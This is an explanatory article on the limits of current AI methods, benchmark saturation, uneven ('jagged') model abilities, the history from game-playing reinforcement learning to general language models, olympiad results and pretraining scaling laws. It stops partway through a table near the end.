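# The limits of current AI methods and how to forecast uneven AI progress

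## What counts as the current methods, a limit on them, and uneven ability?

"Current methods" here means every step of the general recipe shared by the strongest AI systems of late 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable models. A company trains a large neural network (a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values) to predict text and other data, then trains it further by rewarding success on tasks. The company then gives the finished model computing time and software tools to work with.

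Researchers disagree about how far current methods can go. Some expect them to produce systems that match or surpass people at nearly everything. Others expect the methods to reach a limit, though they often mean different things by "limit". The systems' abilities are also uneven. A model can pass a very hard mathematics test and still do badly at office work, so there is no single answer to how good it is.

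### From training data to a working agent

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer breaks text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the network's values so that the right token gets a higher probability next time. The usual measure of error, the loss, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the true next token. A probability of one in four gives a loss of about 1.39, and one in two gives about 0.69. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts, programming and a fair amount of reasoning, because all of these help with prediction.

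OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Some of this is synthetic data that OpenAI generated with earlier models such as GPT-5.6. The data also includes examples of real office tasks that OpenAI had experienced professionals create.

The next stage is post-training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes its aim as turning the pretrained network into an assistant that behaves in line with the company's stated values. The important part for ability is reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. The developer picks problems that a program can mark, such as a calculation with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests. The model writes many attempts at each problem, the program marks them, and the training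 procedure makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to reward. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that models learn through reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought, try different strategies and recognize their own mistakes.

The method suits some subjects much better than others. Metz (2026) points out in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* that a mathematical answer is right or wrong and code passes or fails its test, while nobody can mark creative writing or philosophy so cleanly. This difference matters because post-training now accounts for a growing share of the improvement in models, according to the International AI Safety Report, as reported in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

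Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question. A model can write a few lines of working or many thousands of words before it answers, and users can often choose roughly how much it writes.

An agent is a model connected to tools, for instance a web browser or a terminal that runs code, so that it can carry out a task in many steps. The software around the model, its harness, passes commands to the tools, returns the results, and determines what the model still has in view once a job grows long. Harnesses make a surprisingly large difference. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the nonprofit ARC Prize, drops an agent into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and running costs for one and the same model:

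| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's context features |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| high | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

In the standard harness, the model carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. The other harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. With the standard harness, going from medium to high effort raised the score by 16 points, and each step after that added 3 to 5. However, low effort scored worse than none, and the maximum setting cost the least, presumably because a model that plans well wastes fewer moves. Switching to the other harness added at least 35 points at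 every effort setting. Claims about what a model can do therefore usually depend on the effort setting and harness as well as the model.

### Benchmarks, and what happens when they fill up

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models all score near the top, because they can no longer use it to tell those models apart.

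*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores bunch together well below that level, the benchmark has stagnated instead. The distinction matters here because a real limit on AI would show up in benchmark scores as stagnation.

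Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error to get *R*, then computes exp(−*R*²). A value near 1 means that the gap is small compared with the noise. To keep very large tests from dominating, they treat a test of *n* questions as if it had only √*n*. A 400-question test, for example, counts as 20 questions. If its best score is 95% and its fifth-best is 91%, the standard error is about 8 points, *R* is about 0.5, and the index is 0.78, which they class as high. If the scores are instead 50% and 46%, the index is 0.94. As they acknowledge, the index alone can't distinguish a test that models have nearly solved from one on which their progress has stalled, so it has to be read alongside the scores themselves. Of the 60 language benchmarks they examined, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more.

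Scores can also stall for other reasons. The test may be faulty. OpenAI found that in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, many of the tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions. Or the models may not yet be capable enough. When ARC Prize (2026) launched ARC-AGI-3 on March 25, every frontier system it tested scored below 1% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). In April, Metz reported that the leading systems still failed to master any of the puzzles. By early September, Astra scored close to the maximum. ARC Prize calls this a step change but declines to call it general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of the real world.

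### Three claims inside the word "ceiling"

Someone who says AI is approaching a ceiling may mean that returns are shrinking, that inputs are running out, or that current methods can't produce some abilities at all. Evidence for one often isn't evidence for the others.

Returns shrink when each further increase in computation or data improves a model less than the one before. Suppose each tenfold increase in training computation removes a fifth of a model's errors. An error rate of 20% falls to 16%, then 12.8%, then 10.2%. Each step takes ten times as much computation as the one before and removes fewer errors, but the error rate keeps falling. Good evidence of shrinking returns comes from measuring how error changes with computation or data over several orders of magnitude, with the rest of the setup held fixed. A flattening benchmark score is much weaker evidence, because any score with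 a maximum of 100% has to flatten eventually.

Whether inputs will run out is a question about supply, so the relevant evidence is how much data, computing hardware, electrical power and money developers have, and how fast they are using each up. VentureBeat, reporting on Stanford's AI Index for 2026, says leading researchers have warned of "peak data", the exhaustion of good human-written text. The Index replies that cleaner data now matters more than additional data, and that synthetic data helps in post-training but had not brought the same gains to large general-purpose models. OpenAI evidently finds synthetic data worth using in Astra. Outsiders can't easily judge how close the companies are to running out of data, because the top box on the disclosure form is "more than 10 trillion tokens", and that is the box ticked in Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. A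 shortage would also differ from a flaw in the method, since it would slow progress at a particular time and price, and a new source of data or a cheaper chip could end it.

The claim that some abilities lie out of reach at any scale is the strict sense of "ceiling": a level of ability that a method cannot pass however much data or computation it gets. In the arithmetic above, it amounts to adding a floor under the error rate:

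*E* = *E*∞ + *A* · *C*^(−α)

Here *C* is computation, *A* and α are fitted constants, and *E*∞ is the floor, the error that remains however large *C* becomes. With no floor, each tenfold increase in computation takes the error rate from 20% to 16%, 12.8% and 10.2%, as before. With a floor of 5% and a slightly steeper curve, it goes from 20% to 16%, 13.1% and 10.9%. After a thousandfold increase, the two curves differ by only 0.7 percentage points, which the noise in most benchmarks would hide. After a billionfold increase, the error rates would be 2.7% and 5.9%, but nobody can run that experiment. Curve fitting alone will therefore rarely prove or rule out a floor.

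Better evidence would be a mathematical proof that this kind of network can't perform some computation, even with tools. The next best would be a sound test on which people do well but models don't improve over several generations, even though developers are trying hard to raise the score. A single valid success refutes a claimed limit on that ability. For example, anyone who took the launch scores on ARC-AGI-3 as a limit would have had to retract that claim within six months.

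People also dispute whether a harness that preserves hidden reasoning is part of the current methods or something new. No failure can establish a limit if every addition counts as part of the same method, but a skeptic can explain away every success if any addition counts as a new one. The definition above includes tools and harnesses, which is generous to the current methods but matches what the companies build and sell.

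### Capability profiles and jaggedness

A capability profile lists a system's level of ability on each of many kinds of task. The results in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, form a partial profile. Astra scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests professional work, and 37.1% on the science benchmark GeneBench Pro.

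Those percentages don't yet show that Astra is uneven in any interesting sense, since one test may just be harder than another. Jaggedness is how far a system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses departs from the usual human pattern, so measuring it takes human scores as well. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, subtract the human average from the model's score on each task and divide by the human standard deviation:

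*z* = (model score − human mean) / human standard deviation

On a 2025 mathematics competition, people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, so *z* is 1.99. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, an earlier relative of ARC-AGI-3, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%, so *z* is −1.02. The model was near the top 3% of people on the competition and the bottom 16% on the puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, had *z* values of 2.29 and 0.47, so it was better on both tests and less jagged. A system equally far above people at everything would count as perfectly smooth. Morris and colleagues also condense the whole profile into a single jaggedness index. They offer these two-task figures only to illustrate the method.

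Everyday examples popularized the idea of uneven ability before anyone tried to measure it. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "jagged intelligence" in 2024. Metz describes a software engineer who needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 meters away. He asked several chatbots whether to walk or drive, and they told him to walk. Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad but read clock faces correctly about half the time, compared with roughly 90% for people, according to VentureBeat.

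The related phrase "jagged frontier" comes from an experiment with the April 2023 version of GPT-4, a model now several generations old. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), first circulated as a working paper in September 2023, reports results from 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Every consultant first did one task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and instruction in how to prompt it.

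The main task for 385 of the consultants was to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch. It had 18 subtasks, such as proposing ideas, segmenting the market and drafting a press release. Pretests had indicated that these were within GPT-4's abilities. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more subtasks and worked 25.1% faster, and human graders scored their work about 32% higher.

The other 373 consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 plus instruction. On average, the two AI groups scored 19 percentage points lower. Yet graders who didn't know the correct answer found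 the AI users' recommendations more coherent, rating them 6.9 out of 10 with GPT-4 alone and 7.3 with instruction, against 5.9 for consultants who worked unaided. Even among wrong answers, those written with AI were rated higher.

The researchers designed that case so that GPT-4 would struggle with it, so the 19-point gap doesn't measure how often consultants meet such cases. The evidence that instruction added to the harm is also weak (p = 0.08). The finding that has held up best is that capable professionals relied on the tool where it misled them, even on a familiar kind of problem in their own field. The experiment also measured how people performed with a model, which is different from measuring the model's own abilities across tasks. A model that is right more than half the time can still lower the accuracy of a group that would have been right 84% of the time without it.

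A limit on current methods could stop progress on some tasks but not others. If much of the progress comes from rewards that a program can check, AI could keep improving at mathematics and code while stalling on work that no program can mark. "AI has hit a wall" and "AI is speeding up" would then each be true of some tasks. The pace already varies by task. OpenAI reports that between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, scores rose from 18.1% to 41.4% on AutomationBench but only from 32.3% to 37.1% on GeneBench Pro. A forecaster who used the gain on one benchmark to predict the gain on the other would have been badly wrong, and the average of the two gains is far from both. Forecasters therefore need to judge whether a limit exists and, separately, which tasks it would affect.

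## How did progress move from game-playing programs to general-purpose models?

Between 2013 and 2019, most of AI's famous results came from programs that each learned one game. General-purpose models grew out of separate work on predicting text. Companies only later trained these models heavily with the kind of reinforcement learning that had made the game programs strong. The International Mathematical Olympiad shows the change unusually well because both specialised systems and general models have attempted it since 2024.

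### One network per game

The London company DeepMind introduced DQN in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). It learned games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. The network received only the pixels on the screen and the game score, as the survey *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts, so it had to discover the rules and the useful objects by playing. It estimated *Q*(*s*, *a*), the future score to expect after joystick action *a* in situation *s*. After each move, the training procedure nudged that estimate toward

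*r* + γ · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is the number of points just won, *s*′ is the next screen, and the maximum is over the possible next actions *a*′. The discount γ makes distant points count for less. With γ = 0.99, a point 100 moves away is worth about 0.37 of a point now.

By 2015, DeepMind had tested DQN on 49 games, and it reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. It scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to cross a room full of traps before earning any points. Random play almost never gets that far, so the program had no success to learn from. *Learning to Play* credits a 2020 system with success across 57 Atari games.

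DeepMind used the same network design for every Atari game but trained a new network for each, so skill at Breakout didn't help with Pong. Skill could be fragile even within a game. *Schema Networks* (Kansky et al., 2017) reports that a later Atari learner played Breakout well but played badly when the paddle was moved slightly up the screen.

AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, got much more help. DeepMind gave it the rules, which let it simulate future moves, and about 30 million positions from games between strong human players. One network learned to propose moves, first by copying those players and then by playing against itself. Another learned to estimate who would win, and a tree search used both networks to look ahead. The resulting program played Go extremely well but could not do anything else.

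AlphaZero (2017) was given the rules but no human games, and learned by playing against itself. Training adjusted its network to predict the winner and the moves that its search rated highest. Search finds better moves than the network's first guess, so copying the search improves the network, and a better network makes the next search stronger. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess engine, within hours, and also beat the best programs at Go and the Japanese game shogi. DeepMind used the same algorithm for all three games but trained a separate network for each, so knowledge of one game didn't carry over to the others. The method also needed a perfect simulator, which hardly any real jobs provide.

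MuZero (2019) removed part of that requirement. It learned its own model of how a game responds to moves and used that model to search for good moves. Without being given the rules, it matched AlphaZero at the three board games and set a new record on the Atari games. It still needed vast amounts of practice in the real game and had to be trained from scratch for each new one.

Two other programs played video games with hidden information and very long matches. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a battle game between teams of five. It received the state of the game as a list of numbers, and engineers rewarded it for intermediate gains such as gold as well as for winning. After ten months and roughly 45,000 years' worth of self-play, it beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. That match allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, and the engineers had to alter the network and keep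 training whenever the publisher changed the game.

DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) began by imitating 971,000 human replays of the strategy game StarCraft II. It then trained in a league where some agents were trained only to find the others' weaknesses. It finished above 99.8% of ranked human players, though DeepMind had to train separate agents for the game's three races.

### A superhuman player that amateurs' tricks can beat

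These results all describe average play, usually against opponents trying to play well. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) instead tested KataGo against an adversary trained purely to beat it. KataGo, which builds on AlphaZero's method, was the strongest publicly available Go program. The researchers froze KataGo and let the adversary query its network while searching, to predict its likely replies.

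Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. This adversary may have only exploited a quirk of the rules, so Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing too soon and trained a new one. The new adversary tricked KataGo into letting it capture a large ring-shaped group of stones. Against KataGo with this defense, it won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search and 95.7% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. Against KataGo without the defense, it won 72% of games even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

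The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but amateurs beat the adversary. Human experts also learned the ring trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer added positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a newly trained adversary still won 56% of games against the updated program, even when the program searched 65,536 positions per move. The extra training seems to have made KataGo less vulnerable, but not fully robust.

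The test shows that a player can be far above human level overall without being above it in every position. KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself without finding this weakness, presumably because an opponent like itself would rarely aim for it. A human champion might also reveal odd weaknesses if someone could play a frozen copy of them millions of times.

### Text first, then rewards

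*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., OpenAI, 2020) described GPT-3, a network with 175 billion adjustable values that was trained to predict text rather than to win a game. Its novelty was few-shot learning, in which a user could put a few worked examples in the prompt and the model would continue the pattern without any change to the network. The same model could translate, answer trivia questions and do some arithmetic. Users could give GPT-3 a new task with a few lines of text, whereas DQN had needed a new training run for each one.

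GPT-3's abilities were already very uneven. With examples in the prompt, it got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80% of three-digit ones and 9% of five-digit ones. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it did no better than chance.

DeepMind built Gato (2022) to handle both games and language with a single network. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed and colleagues turned text, images, joystick presses and robot movements into one stream of tokens and trained the network to predict it. Gato reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of 604 tasks, and it matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games. But it had learned its games by imitating recorded play from specialist programs. When the researchers held out the Atari game Boxing and trained Gato on it afterward, its earlier training on other tasks didn't help.

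The successful approach was to apply reinforcement learning to a strong language model. Developers had already used reinforcement learning to make chatbots more agreeable to their users. With o1, in September 2024, OpenAI used it to train long chains of thought. On the 2024 AIME, an American math contest with whole-number answers, the earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each.

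The Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe in January 2025, along with its model R1. For an experimental version, R1-Zero, it took a pretrained model and rewarded only correct answers and the right format. The AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The training procedure compares a group of the model's answers to each problem and gives each one an advantage, which sets how strongly to encourage or discourage it:

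advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and each earns a reward of 1. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model has nothing to learn from, as happened to DQN in Montezuma's Revenge. Pretraining largely explains why the method worked on such hard problems. A model that has read a lot of mathematics will get some answers right before reinforcement learning starts, and training can reinforce those. AlphaGo was also trained first to imitate people and then by reinforcement learning.

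### The Mathematical Olympiad, 2024 to 2026

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school-age contestants six problems over two 4.5-hour sessions. Each problem is worth 7 points, and most of the credit is for a complete proof.

In 2024, DeepMind tested two specialised systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's style of learning and wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 used a language model to guide a symbolic geometry engine. Together they solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the systems then ran for two to three days (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

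A year later, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35, working in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. News coverage such as the South China Morning Post's *Google and OpenAI’s AI models win milestone gold at International Mathematical Olympiad* called both general-purpose reasoning models, which describes OpenAI's entry better than Google's. Luong and Lockhart report that Google trained its model further on theorem-proving data and gave it a collection of high-quality solutions and general hints for IMO problems. OpenAI said its model wasn't specific to the IMO and used no tools or internet, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. However, Google took part officially, and as far as Simon Willison could tell, OpenAI did not.

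Publicly available models were well behind. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on newly released competitions, found that they scored below 40% on the 2025 problems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that the gold medals were still unsurprising, because earlier models already had much of the ability needed and required only modest improvement. A later result supports that view. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that a separate team reached gold level on the same problems by having publicly available models check and revise their own proofs.

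In 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English) announced that their AI models had achieved perfect scores at the maths Olympiad. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that Xiaohongshu's model was the lightest in its family at the time.

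The clearest evidence of generality comes from Claude Opus 5, a model that Anthropic sells for everyday work. In its own test, outside the official contest, Anthropic had the model attempt each of the six problems four times without tools or a harness. A panel of three other models judged all 24 solutions correct, and human experts gave full marks to the six they graded, one per problem.

| System | Score out of 42 | Preparation | How it worked |
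|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | 28 | Built for formal mathematics | Experts translated the problems; two to three days |
| Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | 35 | General model with extra proof training, solutions and hints | Ordinary language, contest time limit |
| OpenAI's experimental model, 2025 | 35 | Not specific to the IMO, according to OpenAI | Ordinary language, contest time limit |
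| NVIDIA's Nemotron system, 2026 | 30 | General model plus two versions trained on proofs | Large search over candidate proofs, contest time limit |
| Claude Opus 5, 2026 | 42 | General model | No tools or harness |

NVIDIA's entry, which Moshkov and colleagues describe, still used specialised training, and its weaker model needed a lot of search. For each problem, the system wrote 384 first attempts, used its own models to critique them, and revised the best for up to eight rounds. The checking models credited proofs of Problems 3 and 6 that official graders gave one point each.

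*AutoFyn Technical Report* (Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues, 2026) tested five general models on the 2026 problems inside ordinary coding agents. Claude Fable 5 scored 42 and GPT-5.6 Sol 40, while three weaker models averaged between 20.7 and 28. A more elaborate harness raised the score of the weakest, GLM 5.2, from 20.7 to 32. But none of the three weaker models solved Problem 3 in 18 runs across both harnesses, so the harness helped only with problems the models could almost solve without it.

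Companies still train general-purpose models in mathematics by rewarding them for solving enormous numbers of problems, and contest problems are close to that training. Unlike in 2024, the mathematical skill is now in the same network as the model's other skills. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes a single workflow, with GPT-5.6 as its main model, that reached the 2026 gold thresholds in mathematics, physics, chemistry and programming. AlphaProof could have competed only in mathematics. By late 2026, general models were also contributing to research-level proofs.

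### What people had expected

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* how advanced AI would arrive. Yudkowsky thought a small project might find a few deep insights and build a general system that improved its own design quickly enough to leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected ability to come from much accumulated knowledge and many specialised tools. He thought many firms would build and trade these, so no single project would get far ahead.

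Yudkowsky was closer than Hanson to the truth about generality. One fairly simple kind of network now writes code, translates and proves theorems, whereas Hanson expected many separate parts. The Go programs also seemed to support Yudkowsky's view, since AlphaZero surpassed centuries of human play given only the rules. Hanson objected at the time that a board game was weak evidence about general intelligence. Language models have largely supported his objection, because they needed trillions of words of human writing, which fits his emphasis on accumulated knowledge.

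Several developers also remained close competitors, as Hanson predicted. The Standard reports that, besides the two Chinese winners, systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI got perfect scores when an investor gave them the 2026 olympiad problems. No project has yet gained a large lead over the others by improving itself. This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's scenario, because in that scenario runaway self-improvement begins once AI can do most of the research on its own.

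Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argued that very advanced AI could consist of many services, each doing a bounded task, and need not be a single agent pursuing its own goals. Some services would develop new ones, automating AI research piece by piece. Drexler got much right about how companies package AI. They sell it as a service, people mostly give it bounded jobs, and harnesses like the one from Hasan and colleagues divide the work among agents that plan, build and review. But the same general model can fill all of those roles. Services that share a model can also share its blind spots, as the NVIDIA checkers apparently did on Problems 3 and 6.

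In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computation had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. He singled out search and learning as the two general methods. AlphaZero closely fits this pattern, since it trained without the human games AlphaGo had used and became stronger. The olympiad results fit too, since general models with more training and more computing time per problem replaced systems designed around formal mathematics.

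Pretraining fits Sutton's lesson less well. It relies on learning and computation, but the network learns human knowledge from text. Sutton has since criticized language models for imitating people instead of learning from experience. The record therefore supports his advice against hand-building expertise into a system, but not the stronger idea that a system does best without human examples. Nobody has yet produced a general model comparable to today's by self-play alone.

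### Where narrow programs still win

Chess is the awkward case for anyone who thinks general models have simply absorbed the older programs' abilities. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, estimated ratings on the scale that the chess site Lichess uses for fast games. GPT-5.6 Sol came out at 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201, against 2730 for the median grandmaster. Their own system, QUEEN, joins a small language model to a dedicated chess network and reached 2697, with about a thousandth as many adjustable values as the leading models. Under the usual rating formula, a player's expected score is

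1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

where *d* is the opponent's lead in rating points. Gemini trails QUEEN by 496 points, so it should score about 5 points in 100 games, counting a draw as half a point. GPT-5.6 Sol should score fewer than 3.

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 weren't in that comparison, and general models have been improving fast. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), the best model tested, OpenAI's o3 at low effort, was rated about 758. The two scales differ, but that can't explain all of such a large gain. The best chess engines are even further ahead. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, on a separate scale for computer players. It also reports that in 2023 GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct played at around 1700 by directly predicting the next move. That is far above o3's later rating, though again on a different scale, so newer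 and more general models had not reliably kept an older model's skill.

General models probably play chess poorly because companies have put little effort into training them for it, not because their design prevents them from playing well. Leela's chess network uses the same basic design, the transformer, and plays at a nearly superhuman level without search. An agent with a terminal could also sensibly run Stockfish to win, but that wouldn't show how well the model itself plays.

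Unfamiliar video games test the ability to learn a new game quickly, which neither DQN nor OpenAI Five had. In July 2026, the month it got a perfect olympiad score, Claude Opus 5 led the interactive test ARC-AGI-3 with only 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). By September, GPT-6 Astra had come close to full marks with a suitable harness.

Commercial games are longer and messier. In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of solving the olympiad's hardest problem by the end of 2026, which it did in July. She gave about the same chance that a model without special training would play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old by then. She expected AI to fall short of top players at Slay the Spire 2, a card game that had not yet come out, if it had no training on the game and only as much time to learn it as a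 person would get, far less than the 45,000 years OpenAI Five had needed to learn its game.

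## How far can scaling go before returns, data or computing power run out?

The move from game programs to general models came largely from scaling, which means training larger networks with more data and computation. How long scaling can continue depends on how much each increase improves a model, and on whether developers can still get the text, chips, electricity and money. More efficient training methods affect both, because they let developers reach the same result with less. Researchers summarize the returns in scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error or score to its size, data or training computation.

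### The pretraining law

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (the adjustable values in the network) and learned from 5 to 500 billion tokens. The researchers fitted this formula to the results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

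*L* is the pretraining loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The term *A*/*N*^*a* is the added loss from the network's limited size, and *B*/*D*^*b* is the added loss from limited training data. *A* and *B* set how large these terms are, and the exponents *a* and *b* set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

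The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the size penalty is 0.083 and the data penalty is 0.163, so the loss is about 1.94. With ten times as many parameters and tokens, the penalties fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss falls to about 1.81. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, so this improvement requires 100 times as much computation.

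Developers can also use the law to decide how to divide a computing budget between model size and training text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues advised in 2020 that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same amount of computation DeepMind had used for the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text as Gopher and beat it on a wide range of tests.

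The resulting rule of thumb, 20 training tokens per parameter, minimizes the loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterward. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers deliberately train small models on far more text than the rule recommends, because small models are cheap to run.

The constants later needed correcting. For a 67-billion-parameter model, the published formula recommended 4.1 trillion tokens, about 60 per parameter, while another of the paper's own methods gave 1.7 trillion. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data and refitted the formula. They got *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2085, *a* = 0.35 and *b* = 0.37, which agrees much better with the 20-to-1 rule. The two versions give these predictions:

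| Parameters | Tokens | Training operations | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10^27 | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 5.9 × 10^29 | 1.72 | 1.83 |
| no limit | no limit | no limit | 1.69 | 1.82 |

In both versions, each hundredfold increase in computation yields about half as much improvement as the one before. But the correction moved the floor by 0.13, slightly more than the improvement the original formula predicts from the first hundredfold increase. The advice about dividing a computing budget is better supported. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found inconsistencies of up to 15.2% in the model sizes used in the 2022 fit, but showed that they hardly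 change the recommended ratio.

### Why a floor on prediction error isn't a known floor on ability

*E* measures how unpredictable the text is, so it doesn't show what a model at the floor could do. Suppose the training data includes a table of very large numbers, each followed by its prime factors. A perfect predictor would have to factor the numbers. A model that reached the floor on all human writing might be far more capable than any of the writers.

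The loss is also an average, and most tokens are easy or unimportant. If one token in a thousand were the decisive step in an argument, and a better model raised its probability of getting that step right from 1% to 90%, users would see a huge improvement, but the average loss would fall by only about 0.0045.

Figures that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 show the same thing in real models. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses going back to GPT-3.5. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), OpenAI measures them on its internal source code. Perplexity, the measure Pachocki prefers to discuss, is *e* raised to the power of the loss. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is, in effect, choosing among.

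GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began resolving open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). In perplexity, that is a fall from 2.7 to 2.1. It sounds tiny for the distance between the first ChatGPT and new mathematics. (These losses can't be compared with the 1.94 above, because code is more predictable than ordinary prose.)

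Reinforcement learning accounts for some of the difference, and the loss doesn't register it at all. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the losses of four OpenAI models alongside their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
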